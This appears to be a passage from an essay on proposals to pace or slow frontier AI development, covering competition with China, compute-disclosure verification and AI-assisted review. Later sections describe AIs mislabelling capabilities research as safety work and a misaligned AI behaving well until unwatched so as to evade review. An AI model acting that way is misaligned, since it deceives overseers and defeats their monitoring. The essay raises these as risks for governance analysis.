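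Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not be much slower overall, because accidents already cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

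These replies support a moderate slowdown better than a long one. They depend on export controls continuing to limit China's access to chips, and on Chinese companies still needing American discoveries. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has about half as much compute as OpenBrain, which leaves much less room to slow down.

Lifland thinks alignment will take many years and accepts that the American lead is far shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international agreements in his essay. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,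 Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What would people lose?

A slowdown also delays the benefits of better AI. Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for serious diseases, and more people would die if such a treatment were found a year later.

Kokotajlo replies that companies could use the compute taken from research to serve customers at lower prices. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before. Kokotajlo also expects that today's AIs, even with no further improvement, would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did.

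This covers only what existing models can do. If a treatment needs a more capable model, patients will have to wait for it, however cheap current models become. The case for slowing down therefore has to rest on the harm it prevents. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the delay isn't justified.

### Can anyone verify a slowdown?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks choosing the speed of AI development makes more sense than pausing it, because progress might resume in worse conditions after a pause. But Leicht says nobody has established what pacing means or how it would work. OpenAI said in October that it would share concrete proposals soon.

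The most detailed proposal so far is verified compute disclosure. In the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company would log every job on its chips, including its user, hours and code. People and AIs would sort the jobs into those that make AIs more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check these disclosures.

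Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods also need verified disclosures of compute allocation, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That would make the slowdown less effective but would not cancel it.

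Classifying the research may be a bigger problem than tracking the chips. Some safety research also makes AIs more capable, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't draw a clear line between safety and capabilities work. They would also have AIs do some of the sorting. If those AIs wanted capabilities research to continue, they could label it as safety work, so auditors would need to check a sample themselves.

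A deal between countries needs verification too. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The team also thinks a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. That depends on the secret project having few chips and not using them much better than the open projects do.

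### Could AI reviewers keep up with AI researchers?

AI companies may have little need to slow down if AIs can expand review as fast as research. A company that doubles its AI researchers can also double its AI reviewers, and a better model that speeds up research can speed up review too. The Claude Code team's experience gives this idea some support, since its changes more than doubled while the share it had to reverse fell. OpenAI already monitors all research use of its frontier models, which people alone couldn't do.

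Amdahl's law applies to review as much as to research, so the part of the review that people still do limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI reviewers pass 1% of the work to people, and output then grows fiftyfold. To keep the human workload the same, the AIs can pass on only 0.02%. People will miss more of what they need to see unless the AIs have become much better, not just faster, at selecting it.

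Supporters can answer that people only need to check whether the reviewers are trustworthy, not a fixed share of the work. Plan A depends on something similar. Kokotajlo isn't sure that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion aligned AIs that are as good as human researchers and think 100 times as fast could plausibly do it in a few years.

But people would have to establish that those AIs were aligned before relying on them. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well until it no longer had to, so a long record of good reviews wouldn't show that it was aligned. In September 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to review Agent-4 without first making sure that Agent-3 is aligned. More compute for reviewers wouldn't fix this, because Agent-3 already reads every line of code that Agent-4 writes.
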